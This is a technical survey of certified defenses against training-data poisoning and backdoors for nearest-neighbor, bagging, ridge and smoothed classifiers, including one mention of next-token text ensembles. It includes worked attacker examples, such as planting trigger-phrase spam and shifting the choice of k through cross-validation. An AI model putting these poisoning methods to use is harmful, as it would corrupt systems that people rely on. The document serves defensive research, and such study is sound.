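Suppose k is 15 and two test inputs have different winning labels but the same runner-up, each with a vote of ten to five. The attacker inserts three examples with the runner-up's label at a point close to both inputs, which displaces the three farthest neighbors of each. If those neighbors all voted for the winner, the runner-up now wins both votes eight to seven. With both gaps at 5 and three poisoned examples, the rNN calculation would have certified one of the two predictions.

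The joint certificate fails for kNN when an attacker can insert training examples or change training inputs. If the attacker can only flip labels, every kNN neighborhood stays the same, and each flip takes a winning vote from at most one test input in the group. The joint certificate would therefore hold for kNN, although Jia and colleagues don't consider this case.

### Dividing the test set into groups

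A group can contain at most one test input per label, so an operator with 10,000 test images of digits has to divide them into groups of ten or fewer. Adding up the groups' guarantees gives a valid bound for the whole test set, but the bound is still pessimistic because it again allows the attacker a fresh budget for each group.

The division matters because some inputs waste a place in a group. Jia and colleagues' method, ISLAND (short for "Isolation and Division"), first sets these inputs aside. Ignoring ties, it sorts the test set at poisoning size e as follows:

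- If the prediction is wrong, or its gap is at most e, the attacker needs no deletions, and no group can help. The input gets a group of its own and counts as broken.
- If the gap is above 2e, the pointwise rule already certifies the prediction. This input also gets its own group.
- The correct predictions with gaps between e and 2e go into shared groups. For each label, the program takes the remaining input with the largest gap, and it repeats this until none are left.

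The attacker can break any one of the inputs in a shared group, so the joint certificate must exclude at least one prediction per group. It can certify at most nine inputs in a group of ten. With two labels, it can certify at most half of these inputs.

Grouping the largest gaps together is a heuristic and isn't always the best choice. Suppose e is 1,000 and two labels each have one input that needs 900 deletions and one that needs 200. ISLAND pairs the two 900s, which certifies one prediction, and the two 200s, which certifies none. Pairing each 900 with a 200 would certify one prediction per pair, because breaking both predictions in a pair takes 1,100 deletions. If the inputs needed 600 and 300 deletions instead, ISLAND's pairing would be better. Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

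On MNIST, joint certification improved the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples. The paper doesn't specify whether this gain, like the one for CLIP, is relative or in percentage points. ISLAND also certified more than random grouping did.

### Collective certificates for ensembles

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) certify a whole test set together for bagging, in which many models each train on a sample of the data and then vote. They assume that the attacker fully controls every model whose sample contains a poisoned example, and use an integer program to search for the poisoned examples that change the most predictions at once.

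For example, suppose three models vote on three emails. Each email gets a correct majority of two to one, and a different model is wrong each time. An attacker who can choose one model to control can overturn any one of the three verdicts, so the pointwise count is zero. But each model is in the majority on only two of the emails, so one verdict stays correct whichever model the attacker controls.

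Unlike the rNN certificate, the program tracks which models each poisoned example reaches, so all test inputs can share one budget without being grouped. Chen and colleagues call the result tight. It is tight given only the information the program uses, which is the contents of the samples and the models' votes, but it isn't exact.

When the program is too large to solve in the time allowed, Chen and colleagues split the test set into small parts, solve each part and add up the damage. The total therefore assumes that the attacker can use the full budget on every part. With one input per part, this gives the pointwise certificate. Larger parts give better bounds, as long as the solver can still finish in time.

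The table shows how many of 10,000 test predictions are certified as correct when the attacker controls a quarter of the models. In these experiments the models train on separate pieces of the data, so one insertion or deletion corrupts at most one model, and one modification corrupts at most two.

| Dataset | Models | Corrupted | Pointwise | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (prices) | 20 | 5 | 7,362 | 7,458 |
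| Bank (telemarketing) | 20 | 5 | 3,817 | 3,881 |
| FMNIST (clothing images) | 100 | 25 | 7,486 | 7,639 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 25 | 2,315 | 2,635 |

The figures for the two image sets come from splitting the test set. Without splitting, the program ran out of time on CIFAR-10 and certified only 2,330.

These gains range from less than one percentage point to about three. Chen and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the reduction in the number of predictions an attacker could change. It reaches 40.1% on Electricity, where the number falls from 142 to 85 out of 10,000 when the attacker controls one of 20 models. They also find that the advantage usually shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. The number of possible attacks rises so fast that one of them probably changes most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

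Bagging probably benefits less than rNN from certifying many predictions together, because a corrupted model can vote against the winner on every test input, whereas deleting a training example in rNN removes votes for only one label.

Chen and colleagues state that their problem is NP-hard because they can write it as an integer program. This doesn't prove hardness, since many easy problems can also be written as integer programs. For ordinary bagging, however, NP-hardness follows from another remark in their paper. If two labels compete and the models agree unanimously, the attacker has to find the smallest set of training examples such that more than half of the models were trained on at least one of them. This is a covering problem known to be NP-hard.

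Others have since computed collective certificates for different learners. Lai and colleagues certify few-shot classifiers against an attacker who must use the same allocation of poisoned examples for all test inputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does the same for ensembles that predict the next token of a text, treating each token as a class.

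For label flips on wide networks, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* gives an exact collective certificate by extending its integer program to the whole test set. For most of the architectures it covers, certified robustness levels off at intermediate budgets, so further flips do little damage. But on a small social network, one well-chosen flip can reduce a graph network's accuracy by 50%.

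### The best attack on kNN is hard to compute

An exact joint certificate requires finding the worst attack on the whole test set. An attacker who inserts examples can target a single test input with mislabeled copies of it, but to target many inputs, the attacker has to find a location that changes as many predictions as possible. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove that this problem is NP-hard, even if k is 1 and the attacker inserts only one example.

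Let each target input be the center of a ball that reaches as far as its nearest training example. With k = 1, an inserted example with the attacker's label changes the prediction for exactly the inputs whose balls contain it. So the attacker's best insertion is a point that lies in as many balls as possible.

The maximum independent set problem asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph such that no two are linked, and the proof translates it into this one. Each node i gets its own feature xᵢ and a ball that contains only points with xᵢ ≥ 0. Each link between nodes i and j gets a ball that contains only points with xᵢ + xⱼ < 0, so no point can be in that ball and in the balls of both nodes. The construction repeats each link's ball as many times as there are nodes, so leaving one is never worthwhile. The best point is therefore inside all the link balls, and the nodes whose balls also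 contain it form a largest independent set.

The hard cases have as many features as the graph has nodes. For a fixed number of features d, an algorithm from 1995 finds the best point among n balls in time proportional to n^(d+1). This is practical for two or three features but not for the dozens or hundreds that image classifiers use.

The hardness result does not protect kNN, because an attack can succeed without being optimal. Vartanian and colleagues inserted ten examples into a training set of 10,000 MNIST images and changed the 1NN predictions for more than half of 50 target images. If their greedy method solves each step optimally, it achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/⌈k/2⌉ of the best possible score. This guarantee is 63% for k = 1 but only 0.025% for the k = 5,000 that Jia and colleagues used, so it is not useful for large k.

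Their experiments also suggest that the pointwise count is sometimes nearly right. With ten random target points, the best single insertion changed an average of 2.7 predictions when the data had two features, and all ten when it had 32. With 32 features, one poisoned dataset was therefore about as bad for every input as the separate worst cases, so a joint certificate could improve almost nothing. Fewer features also weakened the attack on real data. Reducing the MNIST images to 32 features lowered the attacker's score by 26% with one insertion and 12% with twenty, while the classifier's error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%.

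*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gives a near-optimal label-flipping attack on kNN with two labels. The algorithm splits the training points at random into clusters so that any given test point is separated from one of its k neighbors with probability at most ε. It finds the best flips within each cluster by trying every combination, then divides the flip budget among the clusters. On average, the resulting attack changes at most εn fewer predictions than the best one, where n is the number of test points.

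The same calculation could provide a joint certificate, although Ihara Centurion and colleagues only suggest that their framework might extend to defenses. Any attack can change at most the number of predictions changed by the best attack on the unseparated points, plus the number of separated points. But the running time is doubly exponential in the number of features and in k/ε, which is 500,000 when k = 5,000 and ε = 0.01. The method is therefore usable only for very small neighborhoods.

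## Settings tuned on data the attacker has touched

The certificate for neighbor votes holds for a k chosen in advance, and exact counting for ridge regression holds for a penalty λ chosen in advance. Operators usually choose such settings from the training data, most often by cross-validation. For each candidate k, they split the training set into, say, ten groups, classify each group using the other nine, and count the errors. They keep the k with the fewest errors, so an attacker who poisons the training set can influence k as well.

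Suppose a spam filter chooses between k = 51 and k = 201. On clean data, cross-validation finds 400 errors for k = 51 and 401 for k = 201. For one incoming email, the 51 nearest examples vote 30 to 21 for "not spam", but the 201 nearest vote 130 to 71 for "spam". The attacker plants two emails far from the incoming one, labeled so that k = 201 classifies them correctly and k = 51 does not. Cross-validation tests the planted emails too, so k = 51 now has 402 errors while k = 201 still has 401. The filter switches to k = 201 and marks the incoming email as spam. The vote gap of 59 yields a certificate for 29 poisoned examples, even though two poisoned examples changed the filter's decision.

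When k is tuned on poisoned data, the attacker can affect which k is chosen. Li and colleagues call this indirect influence, as opposed to the direct influence of changing a test input's neighbors. The vote-gap rule can't account for it, because k determines which training points vote on every test input.

The radius r in rNN has the same problem. Jia and colleagues matched r to k by comparing accuracy without an attack, which an operator who has only poisoned data can't measure.

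### Bounding the choice of k

Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning*, certify the whole KNN procedure, including the cross-validation that selects k. The attacker can only insert examples, at most n of them. The operator holds the poisoned training set, so the clean set is what remains after removing at most n unknown examples. A prediction is robust if KNN gives the same label for every possible clean set, with k chosen by cross-validation on that set.

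The definition comes from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* and does not cover label flips or deletions. That paper certifies decision trees with a tool called Antidote. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* certifies kNN predictions when the labels of a protected minority group may be systematically wrong.

Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical. For the Iris dataset, which has 135 training flowers, there are about 135 subsets when n = 1, and trying them all took 49 seconds per test flower. When n = 3, there are about 410,000 subsets, which would take about 41 hours per test flower at the same speed.

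The 2022 method, described in the conference slides *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2022), instead bounds the cross-validation error of each k. For each held-out training example, the program checks whether removing up to n other examples could change the prediction. Removing neighbors with the correct label is the best way to make a correct prediction wrong, and removing neighbors with other labels is the best way to make a wrong prediction correct. These checks give a lowest and a highest possible error for each k.

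Suppose the error can be between 6% and 8.5% for k = 5, between 7% and 9.5% for k = 15, and between 8.8% and 12% for k = 45. Cross-validation can never choose k = 45, because k = 5 always has a lower error. It could choose either of the others, so the program must certify the test email for both.

These ranges are wider than necessary because they allow a different set of removals against each held-out example, although only one set is real. Certified accuracy is pessimistic for the same reason. A joint certificate for the held-out examples could narrow the ranges.

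For each k that remains, the program takes the k + n closest examples to the test input, deletes n votes for the winner, and checks whether the winner still leads. For a fixed k, this check is exact for deletions, and it can certify far more than k/2 of them. If the 20 closest emails are all "spam" and the next ones are "not spam", a vote with k = 3 survives the removal of any 18 emails. The vote-gap rule, which also covers modifications, certifies only one poisoned example in this case.

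If every remaining k passes and gives the same label, the prediction is certified. The program may still fail to certify a robust prediction. For example, the removals that would change the vote at k = 15 may not lead cross-validation to choose k = 15.

### Searching for a counterexample

When the 2022 method fails to certify a prediction, the operator doesn't know whether the prediction is fragile or the bounds are too loose. The 2023 method of Li and colleagues tries to settle this by searching for an actual set of removals that changes the prediction.

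It starts with a check that skips cross-validation and applies the vote test to every candidate k. If every k passes and gives the same label, it doesn't matter which one cross-validation selects. The check takes about a second or less, even on large datasets.

If the check fails, then for each k the program calculates the smallest number m of neighbors whose removal would change the vote. A binary search finds m in eight steps when n is 180. Any set that changes the verdict at that k must include at least m of the k + n closest examples, so the program skips all other sets.

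The program then has to find which k cross-validation would choose after each of the remaining removals. A full cross-validation on MNIST can take 30 minutes, so the program stores the errors from the original run and updates them. It rechecks a held-out example only if the removal took away one of the example's neighbors and the quick check can't guarantee the example's result.

If the program finds a set whose removal changes the prediction, it reports the prediction as falsified, with the set as evidence. If it tries every relevant set and finds none that does so, the prediction is certified. If it reaches the 30-minute time limit, the prediction remains undecided.

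A falsified prediction may still be the one that honest data would have produced. Falsification shows only that the operator can't rule out a different verdict if up to n examples are false. In the experiments, the planted examples were random alterations of existing ones, so the sets the program found probably consisted mostly of genuine data.

The update step also assumes that the remaining examples stay in the same cross-validation groups after a removal. If a random shuffle assigns the groups, a single insertion can change all of them. Assigning each example to a group by its hash prevents this, just as using a hash to break ties in distance keeps the tie-breaking order fixed. The quick check doesn't need this precaution, because it covers every candidate k.

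### What the experiments decided

On Iris with n = 2, the search gave the same answers as trying every subset, but took five seconds per flower instead of 51 minutes. It certified 14 of the 15 test flowers and falsified one, while the 2022 method certified 13. On Digits, a small set of handwritten numerals, the search certified 179 of 180 test images against one inserted example and falsified the remaining image. The 2022 method certified 172.

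The table shows the results for larger values of n. The 2022 method can't falsify, so it certified every case it did not leave undecided.

| Dataset | Training examples | n | Certified, 2022 | Certified, 2023 | Falsified, 2023 | Undecided, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 73.3% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| HAR (smartphone sensors) | 9,784 | 97 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
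| Letter (26 letters) | 18,999 | 190 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

Except on Iris, the two methods certify almost the same share. Li and colleagues emphasize that the new method resolves 100% of the CIFAR10 cases, against 36% for the old one, but all the additional cases are falsified predictions. The result is still useful because it shows that the 2022 bounds missed hardly any robust predictions. The new method takes an average of 558 seconds per CIFAR10 image, compared with about one second for the 2022 method.

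The figure for Letter is low because it allows for a lot of poisoning relative to the size of each class. Each letter has about 730 training examples on average, so 190 insertions could equal a quarter of that number. On MNIST, 180 insertions equal only 3% of a digit's examples.

More poisoning can also make it easier to decide whether a prediction is robust. On MNIST, 10% of predictions were undecided at n = 1 and 2% at n = 180. When the attacker can insert 180 examples, a fragile prediction has many counterexamples, so the search finds one quickly.

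The certified shares also depend on which values of k the operator considers. Li and colleagues say that the candidates ranged from 1 to a tenth of the training set. With k = 1, the quick check succeeds only if the n + 1 closest examples all have the same label. It is hard to believe that this holds for 36% of the CIFAR10 test images, where n + 1 is 151. They also report that, before any removals, every candidate k gave the same label as the chosen one, which would be surprising if k ran from 1 to 5,000. The program probably used a shorter list without the smallest values. An operator who includes k = 1 would probably get fewer certificates on such data.

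The vote-gap rule, run for comparison, certified nothing on the first four datasets in the table, 61.9% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR10. The rule can certify 97 poisoned examples only if k is at least 195. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because the rule also covers deletions and modifications but does not account for the choice of k.

### A penalty computed from the labels

The smoothed ridge classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues has a similar problem. The algorithm as they state it takes the penalty λ as a given input, which is fine, but for all their experiments they set it to

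λ = (1 + q) × σ̂² × dκ / (2n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, and κ is the condition number of XᵀX (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest). The noise estimate σ̂² is the sum of squared errors of an unpenalized fit to the training labels, divided by n − d. An attacker who flips labels changes σ̂², and with it λ and every weight. The main text of their paper does not discuss this, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their formulas.

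The certificate assumes that the same function is applied to the observed labels and the honest ones. If the operator computes λ once from the observed labels, the function depends on those labels, and a filter trained on the honest labels would use a different λ. The proof then shows only that r label flips don't change the prediction if λ stays at its observed value.

The operator could instead recompute λ for every random relabeling. The smoothing theorem would then apply, since it holds for any learner. But the score would no longer be a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the Chernoff calculation would be invalid.

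An extreme example shows that the guarantee can fail. Each of 100 training emails has two features. The first is 1 for every email, and the second is 0.001 for half of them and −0.001 for the other half, which makes κ one million. Honest users labeled 99 emails "spam" and one "not spam". The unpenalized fit gives σ̂² = 0.01, so λ is 100 (ignoring the factor 1 + q, since q is only 0.0001). An incoming email with features 1 and 0 scores 99/(100 + 100) = 0.495, just below the threshold of ½, so the verdict is "not spam".

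Now the attacker relabels the one "not spam" email as "spam". All the labels now agree, so σ̂² and λ are zero, the score is 1, and the verdict is "spam". At q = 0.0001, the Chernoff bound and the KL formula certify this verdict against 21 label flips, although one flip produced it.

This example uses deliberately badly scaled features, so it doesn't show how far λ could move on MNIST or Dogfish. But the movement can be bounded. Label flips leave X unchanged, so λ is proportional to the sum of squared errors, and r flips can change the square root of that sum by at most √r. If the sum is 100, it stays between 25 and 225 after 25 flips, so λ stays between a quarter and 2.25 times its observed value. An operator could certify the prediction for every λ in that range, just as the 2022 method certifies every k that cross-validation could choose.

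### Choosing settings without the labels

A simpler fix is to choose λ without looking at the labels. The operator can replace σ̂² in the formula with a constant, since the other terms depend only on the inputs, the noise rate and the size of the dataset. A label of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so ¼ is a safe upper limit, but it may make the penalty much larger than necessary. If σ̂² would have been 0.01, the penalty is 25 times as large, which could reduce accuracy considerably.

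The operator can also guess a typical noise level or estimate it from a small set of trusted labels. A poor guess makes the classifier less accurate, but the proof still holds for both smoothing and exact counting. The certified accuracies that Rosenfeld and colleagues published are therefore correct for an operator who fixed the same values of λ beforehand.

ScaLabelCert, the exact method for wide networks, can avoid the problem too, because its predictions don't depend on the SVM constant C as long as C is small enough.

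Operators who want to tune λ on the reported labels can apply the idea behind the quick check by fixing a list of candidate values in advance and computing the exact radius for each one. Suppose the filter classifies a message as "spam" under all three candidates, with radii of 40, 35 and 22 label flips. After any 22 flips, all three still give "spam", so the verdict is the same whichever one the operator selects. This works for any selection method, including cross-validation with random groups. If one candidate gives "not spam", there is no certificate. Longer lists tend to reduce the certified radius because it is the smallest radius on the list.

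The same method extends the vote-gap rule to a tuned k, against insertions, deletions and modifications. The certified radius is then the smallest radius among the candidate values of k. Each candidate's radius is less than about half its k, so the list of candidates should not include small values.

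## Adding noise to training inputs as well as labels

Attackers who plant a backdoor alter training inputs, usually relabel them, and then alter the test input. Randomizing only the labels can't protect against this, because the proof assumes that no input changes. But randomized smoothing works for any function and many kinds of noise, so a defender can also add noise to the training inputs and the test input. How much the certificate guarantees depends on which of these the defender randomizes.

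### What a backdoor certificate compares

Suppose spammers plant messages in a spam filter's training data that contain an odd phrase as a trigger and carry the label "not spam". Later they send real spam with the same phrase, and the filter labels one of these emails "not spam". A training-only certificate addresses whether a filter trained on clean data would give the same label to this email with the phrase included. A full backdoor certificate addresses whether a filter trained on clean data would give the same label to the email without the phrase, so it also has to limit how the trigger can change the test input.

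The difference matters because a trigger can work without any poisoning. If honest users never report messages containing the phrase as spam, the phrase alone may push a filter trained on their reports towards "not spam". A training-only certificate would then correctly show that poisoning made no difference, even though the spam would still get through.

The neighbor-vote certificate covers changes to the training data, not to the test input. Jia and colleagues tested it on images with a white square in the corner, 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 by 10 on CIFAR10. They compared the predictions with the true labels, so an image that the square alone pushed into the wrong class counted as an error. For a given poisoning size, kNN and rNN certified about as many of these images as clean ones. They explain that the square does not affect the label that a clean classifier predicts.

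This evidence comes from one trigger in one corner of the image. The square covers 3% of an MNIST image and 10% of a CIFAR10 image, and the classifiers compare summaries of edges, which probably change little outside that corner. Another trigger could do more damage.

For rNN, an operator could bound the trigger's effect without adding noise, although Jia and colleagues don't propose this. Suppose the trigger moves the test input's features by a distance of at most t. Then every training example within r − t of the observed input would also have voted on the clean input, and no example beyond r + t could have. The operator therefore counts the winner's votes within r − t and the runner-up's within r + t. If these are 2,400 and 1,000, the vote-gap rule certifies the prediction against 699 poisoned examples combined with any such trigger. Finding t is hard, since a few changed pixels may move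 learned features a long way.

### RAB: Gaussian noise on the training inputs

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add independent Gaussian noise to every training input, train a model on the noisy data, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the majority vote of the models. The attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to each poisoned training input. If the winning label has a vote share of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, the patterns can't have changed the verdict as long as

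√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of a pattern, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the certificate for a noisy image, applied to the whole training set as if it were one very long image. The bound is tight for the given vote shares.

If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r training inputs, the left side becomes √r × ‖δ‖, so quadrupling the number of poisoned inputs halves the pattern length that the certificate covers. With two labels, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the total length must stay below 1.16. That allows a pattern of length 0.23 on 25 images, or 0.116 on 100 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a tenth of its range gives a pattern of length 0.1.

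#### Labels and the test input

The certificate doesn't cover false labels, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has the original inputs but keeps the attacker's labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and they leave a joint defense to future work. Yet they describe a certified prediction as the one the model would make after training on the clean set, which is true only if the attacker didn't change any labels. Otherwise the spam filter might have learned "not spam" from the false labels on the planted messages, even if those messages hadn't contained the phrase.

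The certificate also covers only changes to the training data, even though RAB adds noise to test inputs. Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so each model adds its own noise vector, determined by a hash of the trained model's file, to every test input. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten categories, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. But the vector is part of the model, and the proof treats the model as an arbitrary function of the test input, so the certificate doesn't limit how much a trigger on that input can change the answer.

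The general theorem behind RAB allows independent noise on the test input. If that noise is Gaussian with the same σ, the trigger would add its squared length as one more term in the sum on the left side.

#### The cost of training many models

Weber and colleagues estimated the vote shares by sampling, training 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. The number of models limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the operator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above 99.3%, which limits the total length to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 10,000 models all agreed, the limit would rise to only 1.60.

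They reduced the computation needed for training by fine-tuning pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. With so few images, a certificate can cover a large share of them. Adding a pattern of length 0.1 to all 60 MNIST images gives a total length of 0.77, well within the limit. On the full MNIST training set, adding the same pattern to 1% of the images (600) would give a total length of 2.45, which no vote of 1,000 models could certify at this noise level.

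#### Smoothed nearest neighbors without sampling

For kNN, Weber and colleagues calculate the vote shares without sampling noise. They divide distances into a fixed number of bands, 200 in their experiments. The squared distance between a test input and a training input with Gaussian noise follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, so they can calculate the probability that each training example falls in each band.

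Take k = 1 and two training emails:

| Training email | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spam" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "not spam" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If ties go to the "spam" email, it is the nearest neighbor with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.89. At σ = 0.5, the certificate then covers total pattern lengths up to 0.61.

For larger k, the program goes through every split of the k votes that makes a label win. For each split, it tries each training example as the last one to enter the neighborhood, and each band where that example might fall. Once these are fixed, the numbers of closer examples with each label are independent. The program can therefore compute the probability for each label separately, adding one training example at a time, and multiply the results.

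The running time grows at most like k^(2+C) × n² × L × C for n training examples, C labels and L bands. This is practical for the experiments, which used k = 3 and took 2.5 seconds to certify one input. With two labels and the k = 5,000 used for the vote-gap certificates, k^(2+C) alone is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

The algorithm computes the vote shares exactly, but the radius still comes from the Gaussian bound, so the classifier may be robust to larger patterns than the certificate covers. With k = 3, the vote-gap rule certifies robustness to at most one poisoned example, but that example can be anything. The smoothed version can cover changes to many training inputs, as long as the changes are tiny and the labels stay the same.

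#### Results

The table shows results for a one-pixel pattern of length 0.1. Spambase is a set of emails, each described by 57 numbers. The last two columns cover only the triggered test inputs on which the attack fooled the undefended model, which would therefore score 0% on them.

| Data and model | Undefended, clean inputs | RAB, clean inputs | RAB, under attack | RAB, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
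| MNIST, neural network | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette, neural network | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |
| Spambase, kNN | 98.7% | 98.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |
| MNIST, kNN | 83.2% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, kNN | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

These certified figures leave out every input that the undefended model got right, so they can't be compared with certified accuracies on whole test sets. RAB lowers the neural networks' accuracy on clean inputs only slightly. On MNIST, a detector that clusters a network's internal activations and removes suspicious training images got 64.3% right under attack, more than RAB, but it offers no guarantee. Weber and colleagues attribute kNN's poor results on images to its simplicity. The networks also had an advantage because they started from pretrained weights, while kNN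 measured distances between raw images.

### BagFlip: a small sample with random flips

Every RAB model trains on every poisoned input. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) certifies plain bagging, which instead trains each model on a small random sample, so that many models never train on a poisoned example. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines sampling with noise.

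BagFlip trains each model on k examples drawn at random with replacement. Before training, it changes each feature of each drawn example to another value, chosen at random, with probability 1 − ρ. It can change labels the same way. Features must therefore take a limited number of values, such as black or white for a pixel. To defend against backdoors, BagFlip also flips features of the test input.

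The attacker may modify up to r training examples, changing at most s features (or s − 1 features and the label) in each one, and may change up to s features of the test input. The certificate guarantees the same prediction as with clean training data and a clean test input, so it is a full backdoor certificate. It does not cover insertions or deletions.

#### The bound

The proof follows the Neyman–Pearson argument for label flips, where one count was enough to sort the random samples by how much more likely the attack makes them. BagFlip needs two:

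- the number c of poisoned examples in the sample
- the number t of features in which the noisy sample disagrees with the clean data, minus the number in which it disagrees with the poisoned data

The ratio between a sample's probabilities under clean and poisoned data depends only on t, and c determines how likely each t is.

Suppose the attacker changes one pixel in each of 600 MNIST training images, 1% of the 60,000. There are two labels, and each model trains on a sample of k = 100 black-and-white images with ρ = 0.8. About 37% of the samples contain no poisoned image. Plain bagging counts the other 63% as controlled by the attacker, so it can't certify even a unanimous vote.

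With the flips, a sample that contains a poisoned image still carries some evidence, since 20% of clean pixels flip by chance and 20% of the attacker's pixels flip back. By the two-count calculation, the prediction is safe if the winner has more than about 89.6% of the vote. If the attacker may also change one pixel of the test image, the requirement rises to about 95.6%. This trigger raises the requirement so much because it affects every model, while more than a third of the models are trained without any poisoned images.

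#### Where it beats plain bagging

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST for each share of training images that the attacker may modify. All three methods use k = 100, and the test images contain no trigger.

| Method | One pixel per image: 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | Any change to the image: 0.53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bagging | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% | 61.5% |
| BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
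| BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% |

BagFlip outperforms plain bagging when the attacker poisons many images but can change only one pixel in each. Plain bagging's result is the same however many pixels the attacker changes per image. At ρ = 0.8, BagFlip does worse than plain bagging once the attacker can change eight pixels per image.

On the EMBER malware dataset, BagFlip did better than plain bagging at large poisoning sizes, even when the attacker could change every feature of the poisoned examples. With 0.2% of the training examples poisoned and k = 300 for both methods, BagFlip with ρ = 0.95 certified 30.4% of test examples and plain bagging certified none. The noise barely strengthens the proof against such an attacker, so BagFlip probably did better because its noisy models agreed with each other more often.

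#### Backdoors and computing cost

On images of 1s and 7s, with ρ = 0.95 and at most one changed pixel or label per example, BagFlip classifies 97% of the test images correctly. It certifies 81% against a one-pixel trigger when no training data are poisoned, and 60% when 0.5% are. A neighbor-vote certificate doesn't cover triggers, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy when no training data are poisoned.

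*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) earlier applied noise to the whole training set and found that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness. Its method certifies 36% on the same task with no poisoning and nothing at 0.5% poisoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, computing its bound for all of MNIST would take about 8,000 terabytes of memory, and the published result used only 100 training images.

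On images of 0s and 1s with 3% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip with ρ = 0.7 certifies 91.9% of test images and RAB certifies none. In the same comparison, RAB also certifies 0% on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images, although its accuracy there is 73.3%. RAB's training-only condition always holds when no training images are poisoned, so these figures probably also account for a trigger in the test image.

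On the full CIFAR10 dataset and on EMBER, BagFlip's backdoor radius is almost zero.

Training 1,000 MNIST models takes about 16 hours on one GPU, the same as for the other methods. Computing the bound takes 85 hours on one processor core, compared with 16 seconds for plain bagging. Zhang and colleagues reduce the 85 hours to two by assuming the attacker succeeds on the rare samples that contain many poisoned examples. With k = 150 and 0.5% poisoning, they only need to examine samples with up to six poisoned examples, because the rest have a total probability of about 0.00001.

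The operator can reuse the same models for many test inputs by dividing the allowed error probability among them, but the more inputs there are, the larger the vote share required for each. After a fixed number of predictions, the operator has to train new models.

### Separate limits for examples, inputs, labels and triggers

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Evan Rose and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, sets separate limits on the number of training examples the attacker modifies, the change to each example's input, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Like BagFlip, the framework does not cover attacks that insert or delete training examples.

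The defender draws a random sample of the training data and adds noise to the sample's inputs and labels and to the test input. RAB is the special case without sampling or independent test noise, plain bagging is the case without noise, and BagFlip is the case where inputs and labels flip at the same rate. Rose and Oprea recover BagFlip's certificates exactly, and they also recover plain bagging's certificates for attacks that modify training examples.

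To certify a prediction, they bound the difference between the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data. They pair up samples that draw the same examples and group the pairs by the number s of poisoned examples drawn. With Gaussian noise, if the attacker moves each poisoned input by at most a and the test input by at most b, the distance within a group is at most

√(s × a² + b²) / σ.

The program converts this distance into a divergence for each group and averages over the groups, weighted by their probabilities. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For k = 100, 1% poisoning and a = σ = 1, the winner's vote share can fall by at most 29 percentage points without a trigger (b = 0). With b = 1, the bound rises to 50 points, which is too loose to certify anything. Hockey-stick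 divergences give tighter bounds for large majorities. With the same trigger, they show that a winner with 99% of the vote keeps more than 80%.

Sampling accounts for most of the advantage over RAB. A sample contains one poisoned image on average, whereas every RAB model would train on all 600 poisoned images. On images of 1s and 7s, with a = b = 1, RAB certifies nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the framework retains over 45% certified accuracy at 2%. That is below the 50% a constant classifier would get on two equally common classes.

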